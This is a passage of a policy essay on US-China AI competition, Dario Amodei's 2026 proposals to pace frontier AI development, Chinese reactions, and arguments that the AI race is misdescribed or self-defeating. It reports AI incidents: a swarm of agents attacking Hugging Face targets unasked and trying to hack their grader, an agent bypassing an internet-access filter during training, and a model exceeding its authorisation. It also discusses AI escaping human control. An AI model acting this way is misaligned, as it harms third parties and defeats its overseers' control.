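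Nobody can directly test the claim about decisive advantage before it matters, because it concerns weapons and software that mostly do not exist. Historical cases and the state of nuclear forces still provide evidence for or against it. Whether anyone could check that China was keeping a promise is largely an engineering question about chips and data centres, and the answer could change if governments funded research on it.

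Evidence can only partly settle whether racing is riskier than losing the race. Two officials could agree on how likely an AI catastrophe and Chinese dominance each are, and still disagree about which would be worse.

### Beijing's argument

China's foreign ministry neither accepted nor refused a slowdown when a reporter asked about Amodei's essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The commerce ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), which cites the Global Times.

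The strongest Chinese case starts with a right to develop. In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi Jinping said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. China also needs the gains more. Its income per head is less than a fifth of America's at market exchange rates, so a general slowdown would make a much poorer country wait for higher productivity. The United States industrialised without asking anyone's permission, and China lost most of its share of world manufacturing in the same period. A Chinese official who knows that history has little reason to let an American decide when the next industrial revolution should slow down.

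Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed to a conflict in Amodei's proposal. Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide would eventually need China's cooperation, but he also wants to slow China down with limits on chips, computing power and models, so China would be accepting a voluntary limit in addition to limits it never agreed to.

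Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, has said that Chinese officials see the limits Americans propose as a trap. His own 2022 speech about keeping as large a lead as possible gave them some reason to, because a Chinese official who has read it will find it hard to believe that a later request to slow down is only about safety.

The commerce ministry's inference from the essay is much weaker. Amodei runs a private company, Anthropic. Trump had rejected Amodei's proposal, and the Trump administration had barred Anthropic from government work, although a federal judge later ruled the ban illegal. The essay is therefore poor evidence of what the American government wants, and the chip controls are far better. Ma and Xiang were speaking to a state-run newspaper, so their comments are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese experts think in private.

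Doubting Amodei's motives does not refute his warning either, because he might want the United States to stay ahead and also be right that AI is becoming dangerous. Vance's "Trojan horse" charge has the same weakness, and his view of the companies is strikingly close to that of the Chinese commentators.

China's leaders acknowledge the danger. Xi's 2023 initiative also called for AI always to remain under human control, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and had to be safe, reliable and controllable. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay the day after Amodei's. He asked for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Chen worried that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system, ideology and critical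 infrastructure, whereas Amodei worried that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet within a year.

A government can also sincerely want to keep AI under human control while developing it quickly. Trump said much the same in Shenzhen when he told the other leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

### Losing a lead, or being stuck behind

The two governments use similar words but fear different things. To see why, suppose that at the present pace China's best models will match today's best American ones in six months.

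If the United States alone drops to half speed, China catches up in a year. The United States fears this, especially if its lead was protecting it from something. If both drop to half speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but China needs twelve months instead of six to reach today's American level. If both stop, the gap becomes permanent. An equal slowdown therefore sounds fair to the United States, but it preserves the lead that China is trying to close.

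Beijing therefore has no obvious reason to object if American companies slow down by themselves, and its ministries' complaints were about confrontation and hegemony. China objects to a joint slowdown, especially one that leaves the chip controls in place.

China made the same objection in 1963, when it denounced the treaty banning most nuclear tests as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. It tested its first bomb the following year. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as a legally recognized nuclear power that had long had its own arsenal.

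Aschenbrenner proposed a deal with China modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits if China accepted limits. He thought China would agree because it would have no other option. To Beijing, that would look like the trap Sullivan described, and it gives China a reason never to end up in that position. The American case for building a lead before negotiating and the Chinese case for catching up before negotiating therefore reinforce each other.

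Some agreements are still possible. For example, a rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would leave both sides free to develop AI, so it would not take away the leader's lead or stop the follower from catching up. Before his September summit with Xi, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the two governments had just held talks on AI.

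### If only China held back

Most of the debate is about whether the United States can slow down alone. If China slowed down alone, the effects would be different because China is behind.

If the most dangerous systems are the most capable ones, they will probably appear first in American laboratories, and a slowdown in Chinese training would do little to delay them. It would widen the American lead, which would make it easier for the United States to slow down too, but nothing would oblige it to. In the earlier example, a year of Chinese progress at half speed would widen the gap from six months to twelve. An American official who believed that AI could give one country a decisive advantage might see the wider gap as a chance to secure it.

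China would also get little credit for slowing down alone. Its laboratories are already short of advanced chips, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had slowed their training by choice or for lack of chips. Supporters of the chip controls could take the slowdown as proof that the controls work. If American officials cannot verify a slowdown that China has promised, they cannot easily verify one it makes without a promise.

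Chinese restraint might matter more politically than technically. American officials justify speed by saying that China will not stop, and visible restraint would make that harder to argue. Steps that outsiders can observe would therefore have more political effect than cuts in training, which are harder to see.

Cyber operations are a poor place for the two countries to start slowing down. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) notes that neither country can easily call for restraint while both are testing what frontier models can do in a cyberattack. Outsiders also could not tell whether a secret programme had ended.

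Limits on release are more promising. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that allow anyone with enough hardware to run and alter the models. Once the weights are public, no government can recall the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. If Beijing told its companies to hold back the weights of models that were good at hacking or at helping to build biological weapons, other countries would be safer, and anyone could check whether the weights were online. China's lower ranking would not reduce the benefit much, since a freely available model can be dangerous without being the best in the world. But China would have to give up some of the openness it values. Its companies compete with American ones by being open and cheap, and Xi has presented China to the developing world as a pioneer of open-source AI.

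## The case that the leader can slow down within its lead

A country that leads in AI by six months can give up some of that time and still be ahead. Some people therefore want the leader to use part of its lead for safety and keep the rest, as a middle position between racing at full speed and letting its rival win. Aschenbrenner suggested something like this in 2024, but he wanted the United States to build a longer lead first. Amodei argued in two essays, in September and November 2026, that American companies should start slowing down with the lead they already have.

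The size of the lead limits how long a slowdown can last. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, China catches up in one year if American companies drop to half speed, and in two years if they drop to three-quarters speed. Either way, the slowdown delays American models by six months in total, which is the size of the original lead.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so using them to study the risks of misalignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong.

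Two developments convinced Amodei that this research now needs more time. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because companies use their models to help build the next ones. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he fears it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

The second is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The attack is good evidence that agents can behave this way, but the timeline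 is only his estimate.

### Three steps and a limit

Under pacing as Amodei describes it, training goes on, but outsiders confirm that each company has taken enough time to align and safeguard its models. He proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
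2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. It would give the evaluators desks, badges, laptops and roughly the same permissions as its own risk assessors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

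In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee could see, because they have intellectual property to protect. This is a serious weakness, since Amodei relies on the evaluators to make every other promise verifiable.

The second step is harder because companies have to agree on what they are limiting. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, mention several candidates, including a model's capabilities, its compute, and how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. Nathan Lambert, a guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so they would need the government's help. If one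 major developer stayed out, Leicht thinks the world would face almost as much risk as before.

Nearly 1,400 people at frontier AI companies had already asked for some of the missing tools by signing "Pacing the Frontier", a statement released at the end of July. According to Leicht and Singer, who quote the statement, the signatories wanted the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Someone could sign it without believing that it is time to slow down. Singer thinks such tools are essential because rival companies and governments do not trust each other, but he says the science of verification is at an early stage.

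For the third step, Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement might follow. He considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be very hard to verify.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's position as being that, until China agrees to something, democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports. He would protect the lead by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping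 smuggling and the theft of models, and making distillation harder. He thinks widening the lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

Amodei says that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he also says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Using up the whole lead would therefore gain a year at best and leave the United States with no lead. Gaining two years would require a longer lead, an agreement with China, or China slowing down when America does because it has less to copy. This explains why his essay on safety discusses chips at length.

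### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he is confident about safety or how he would find out if he was wrong.

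Part 2 turns the plan into an outline for legislation. It has five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release.
- The government or licensed outsiders test models, and can block both releases and internal training.
- Evaluators work inside each company.
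- A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A company may not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he supports three bills on chip exports alongside these rules.

The newest idea is a waiting period. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data or to speed up the mathematics on their chips, and Amodei does not want to ban that. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build another, with no human involvement. He says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. To separate the two, he would make companies wait 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With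 A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

The wait would slow a company down by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the older model in the meantime. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. A 60-day wait causes a 20-day delay if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and a 40-day delay if it makes research three times as fast. The rule therefore slows companies most when self-improvement is strongest, which is when Amodei is most worried about it.

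Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, with an exemption for safety and security research. By the same formula, a 14-day wait delays research by less than five days if the new model speeds research up by half. The company has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to make that model better aligned and its weights harder to steal.

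Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this policy is hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who wants to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading Part 2, he changed the 50 to 85. Assuming that Anthropic loses control after six more generations of models and that all progress stops during each wait, he calculates that the policy would delay the loss of control by 84 days. He acknowledges that the second assumption is generous. If the older model keeps working during each wait, and each new model is 50% faster than the last, the delay is 28 days.

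Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, unconditionally. Amodei's defenders can reply that stopping alone would delay little if OpenAI and Google carried on, but this is a much weaker argument against a 60-day wait than against stopping altogether. A 20-day delay would set Anthropic back less than the six weeks it has already given up.

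### What the companies have held back

Before 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Here the competitors are OpenAI and Google, but Amodei later applied the same rule to China.

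The summer's incidents then led both companies to hold back more than they had planned. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment. Axios reported on 18 August that the pause lasted two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which had similar but milder incidents, stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

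On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round a filter on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead connected the pause with earlier incidents. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what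 it was authorised to do.

These pauses are only modest evidence that companies will give up an advantage for safety, because a company whose agents have just attacked somebody has strong commercial and legal reasons to stop and fix them. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence, because Amodei says no incident caused it. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and Parekh reports that over 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, joining dozens who had already moved. This goes further than the February policy requires, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them as easily as it dropped the earlier promise.

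Not all other companies have followed Anthropic's restraint. Freedom Bunker notes that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. This weakens the effect of Anthropic's restraint, but it also means that the restraint hardly reduces the American lead over China, because the country's lead is that of its best company. When Anthropic waits six weeks and Google does not, Anthropic loses ground to Google. The United States starts to use up its lead only when all its frontier companies slow down together, which is also when the slowdown starts to improve safety much.

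### Whether it helps China

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump that America has to win. He sees two ways to do it and thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. One is to release the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. China already leads there, and people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months. Amodei wants inspectors inside companies, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but an owner can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights.

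That drawback is real but limited. Amodei's rules would stop an American company only from giving away a frontier model that had not passed its tests. The company could still give away a model some way behind the frontier, and Chinese companies have won their users with models that mostly trail the American ones.

For Leavy, the other way to win is to reach superintelligence first, and Amodei's limit is supposed to prevent China from doing so. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also thinks China is too far behind to take advantage. Castillo and Chan, however, write that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures. If those measures are the right ones, the lead is close to zero, and Amodei's limit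 would allow hardly any slowdown. People who accept the argument for slowing down within the lead could therefore still disagree about how much slowing it allows.

### Safety or containment

Beijing called the essay containment, and some Chinese researchers agree. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read blog post that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* says that many Chinese AI researchers are starting to see American talk of safety as nothing but anti-Chinese ideology. Any slowdown in China would depend partly on people like them. Liu also said he keeps working because other companies' models would advance even if he held back, which is the argument politicians in Washington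 make about China.

Amodei says openly that he wants to slow China down and widen the American lead, and he reasons that the lead makes the safety work possible. The charge that he presents containment as safety is therefore not quite right. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by Castillo and Chan, asked a harder question: if Washington wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while denying it frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The narrow agreements are a partial answer, since a ban on AI help with biological weapons does not require equal access to chips. A joint limit on the pace of AI development, though, would face Beijing's objection to freezing the American lead.

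Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he says, China could "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". Bauschard asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and points out that someone still has to manufacture the drones. He also says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey China.

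The second criticism is unfair because the passage covers both possibilities, but the first is stronger. If a Chinese lead of a few months would do little harm, the United States could slow down by more than its lead, and Amodei's limit would be too strict. If a Chinese lead would be disastrous, the United States should not let its own lead shrink to near zero, especially when nobody can measure that lead to within a month or two. The limit makes most sense if falling behind is dangerous and being narrowly ahead is safe, and Amodei needs to argue that this is the case.

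### Who gains from a slowdown

When Amodei published the first essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A slowdown benefits whoever is ahead, and warnings about the power of AI also advertise the product.

The later steps look less like marketing, since a company that delays its next model and holds back releases gives up revenue. But Anthropic's shares, which it had sold at $83, rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day of Part 2, according to Parekh. One morning's trading proves little about anyone's motives, though it suggests that investors expected the delay to cost the company less than Amodei implied when he called six weeks "very substantial".

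Karpf concludes that somebody other than Amodei should set the pace, and Amodei largely agrees. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he asks Congress for rules that would bind Anthropic too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing as a reason to prefer law to promises. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died.

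Rules can also protect incumbents. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the leading laboratories can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules. The rules would apply only near the frontier, so most small companies would never have to deal with them, but a challenger about to catch up with Anthropic would.

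## The case that the race is misdescribed or defeats itself

Amodei and the officials who reject his plan agree that China is trying to beat the United States to the most powerful AI. Some critics say it isn't, or that "race" is the wrong word for what the two countries are doing. Others accept that there is a race, or that there soon could be, but say winning would not make the winner any safer.

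People often treat these objections as one, though either could be true without the other. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a hypothetical event where chess champions play hard although all the prizes are for checkers. They are clearly playing chess, but their effort doesn't show that chess will win them anything. Similarly, the speed at which companies build AI isn't evidence that speed is in anyone's interest.

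### A race with no finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that a race needs a finish line. The space race had one in the first Moon landing, but a country that leads in AI this year must keep leading next year. The only lasting way to win would be to disable the loser by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening to annihilate it. They think politicians who mean this by winning should say so openly.

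They also argue that a lead in AI erodes as ideas spread to rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. They admit that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, because copying them takes factories, enormous capital and unwritten know-how. AI runs on chips made with those machines, so part of the American lead may be harder to copy than its models.

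Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for the view that the race has no finish line. Proponents of that view reply that returns usually diminish, that hardware and electricity will limit progress, and that rivals will catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves. The last claim is doubtful, because if two countries improve at the same rate six months apart, the follower stays six months behind. The significance of that gap depends on how fast they improve. If some measure of capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower, but if it doubles every two months, the leader is eight times as capable. Being first could therefore matter a great deal for a while, even without a finish line.

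James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects mainly to the military metaphor. He says AI is a software tool, the competition is mostly commercial, and nobody agrees on how to measure who is ahead. Countries in earlier arms races could count battleships or missiles. With AI, people can support almost any story by choosing carefully among figures for researchers, investment, chips and business adoption. Lewis thinks the figures point to an American lead, with twice as many private-sector researchers as China and almost three times the investment.

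Scharre also rejects the label, but for the narrower reason that military budgets have not grown fast enough. Lewis goes too far when he says that AI is "not easily made lethal", since Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Something also does not have to be a weapon to cause a security dilemma, as the railway to Seistan shows. Lewis is right that "arms race" is a poor guide to who is ahead, but the competition could still be dangerous.

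### Who tells the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the tale of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that American companies are racing each other to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, and using China as the justification.

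Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), by one of his co-authors, gives examples:

- In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman warned American spy agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI could not compete without billions of dollars of public money. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese companies.
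- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

Companies also use the idea of a race to support opposite policies. Anthropic says America must keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. An official who accepts that there is a race still has to decide which policy is right.

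These people had something to sell, but they could still have been right about China. Checking whether they were requires looking at what China does.

### What China says and does

In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets for adoption of AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Transformer reports that the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent purpose is to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

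State support mostly fits this picture. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described policies to supply firms of all sizes with compute and data, and found no sign of a Manhattan-style project for AGI. The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would need.

The heads of Chinese AI companies are more ambitious. Those of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Their companies have spent far less than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its share sale, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the low spending may reflect American rules that keep the best chips out of China, rather than a lack of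 ambition. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

Some official behaviour does look like racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a trillion-yuan investment (roughly $140 billion) announced by the state-owned Bank of China, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The money could fund factory robots as easily as frontier models, so it is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. The travel advice is slightly stronger evidence, because it suggests Beijing thinks these people know things worth guarding.

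China's official position shifted slightly in 2026. The Five-Year Plan released in March commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a goal that the AI Plus plan had not mentioned. The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to the English "AGI". In October, Rendall and colleagues still did not think that China was obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

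There is fairly good evidence that the Chinese state was not running a crash programme for superintelligence. The evidence is not conclusive, because much of it comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors, who rely heavily on public documents, which would not show a secret military programme.

There is much less reason to conclude that no race exists. If Scharre is right that countries gain power by putting AI to use, then a plan to spread AI through the whole economy is how a government would race. The Trump administration partly shares this view. David Sacks, while he was the White House AI czar, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology, and another White House adviser called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. The two governments may therefore be competing over AI adoption rather than AGI. In that contest, the United States could train new frontier models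 more slowly without losing much, because companies can keep spreading the models they already have.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set aside the question of what China wants. They take two assumptions from people who favour a race to superintelligence and ask what else follows from them:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.
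2. States care most about their own survival, and they understand what superintelligence could do.

Together these assumptions make a strong case for racing, because no state that cared about survival would let a rival build superintelligence first. But the first assumption is demanding, since it requires superintelligence to overcome China's nuclear deterrent, as Aschenbrenner thought it could, and to arrive in a sudden leap. Rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete.

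Now consider an American project from Beijing's side. If both assumptions are true, the project threatens China's survival, and China has to stop it before it succeeds. China might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, and hope that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of this, and none of them helps the case for racing:

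- China might not understand what is at stake. But then it isn't racing, so the United States doesn't need to.
- The United States might hide the project. But it is hard to hide that much construction, electricity use and hiring.
- China might expect to win. But then the race is so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. The United States gains no lead if China can steal the research, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack.

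The next danger is that the United States builds superintelligence and loses control of it. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they point out that a system able to defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it, and that the sudden leap racers expect would leave very little time to develop ways to control it.

Even a system that obeyed its owners would be dangerous at home. It would make a coup much easier, because a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment could use it to overpower the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic America would be better than one led by China, but they doubt that American democracy would survive a project built quickly and in secret.

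A country has to get past all three dangers to win in any useful sense. If it had an 80 percent chance of getting past each one (an invented figure), its chance of getting past all three would be about 51 percent.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the scores are invented, and changing them can change the result considerably. If racing alone scored 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival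 would hold back.

In this scheme, the worst outcome for a country is to hold back while its rival races. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which America sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. They say America would build it if both outcomes were equally bad. Their argument therefore supports an agreement much more than stepping back alone.

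### How a defender of racing can reply

A defender could give up the first assumption and say that AI brings large but gradual advantages. That removes much of the reason for China to attack. It also removes the reason to race regardless of the consequences, because a country can tolerate losing a little of an ordinary lead. Katzke and Futerman do not object to wanting America to keep a general technological advantage.

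The best reply denies part of the second assumption. Katzke and Futerman treat a rival's understanding of superintelligence as all or nothing, but a government could believe in it enough to fund its laboratories and not enough to bomb a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, yet they give some of the best reasons to doubt that China would strike. Leaders who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop the project, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. A defender of racing can add that America's nuclear weapons would still deter China while superintelligence was in development, which is when China would have to attack.

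This reply gets weaker as the race goes on. Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked one over Soviet missiles in Cuba. (Some strategists hope that threats of sabotage would keep both sides from getting that far.)

The reply also uses the evidence that China isn't racing. If Beijing doubts that superintelligence is close, it has little reason to attack American data centres, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's findings make one of Katzke and Futerman's three dangers less likely. But the findings also weaken the case for racing, and they don't reduce the other two dangers, which would exist even without China.

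For those two, a defender has to argue that losing would be worse. Aschenbrenner thought that a comfortable lead would let America spend extra time on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the government would want to, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also doubt that America could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. As for power at home, a defender can say that American courts and elections are better safeguards than anything in China. That is true today, but a secret crash programme would weaken them. Leaving the work to several competing companies would spread power more widely, but it would also make the research easier to steal.

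*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* adds that defenders of the race must show that seeking a decisive advantage is still America's best option after its rivals have responded, a requirement they often forget.

### How a false belief in a race can come true

Suppose China isn't racing, but Washington thinks it is and speeds up. Chinese officials see the new data centres and hear the talk of dominance, so they speed up too. Washington's belief is now true, and China's response looks like proof that it was true all along. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition".

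There are small signs of this in AI. The White House published its plan to win the race in July 2025, a few days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting around that time said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that American chip controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Neither example shows that Beijing has decided to race for superintelligence.

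The "missile gap" is a much clearer case. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles itself, tended to give the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, and in early 1961 he sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes.

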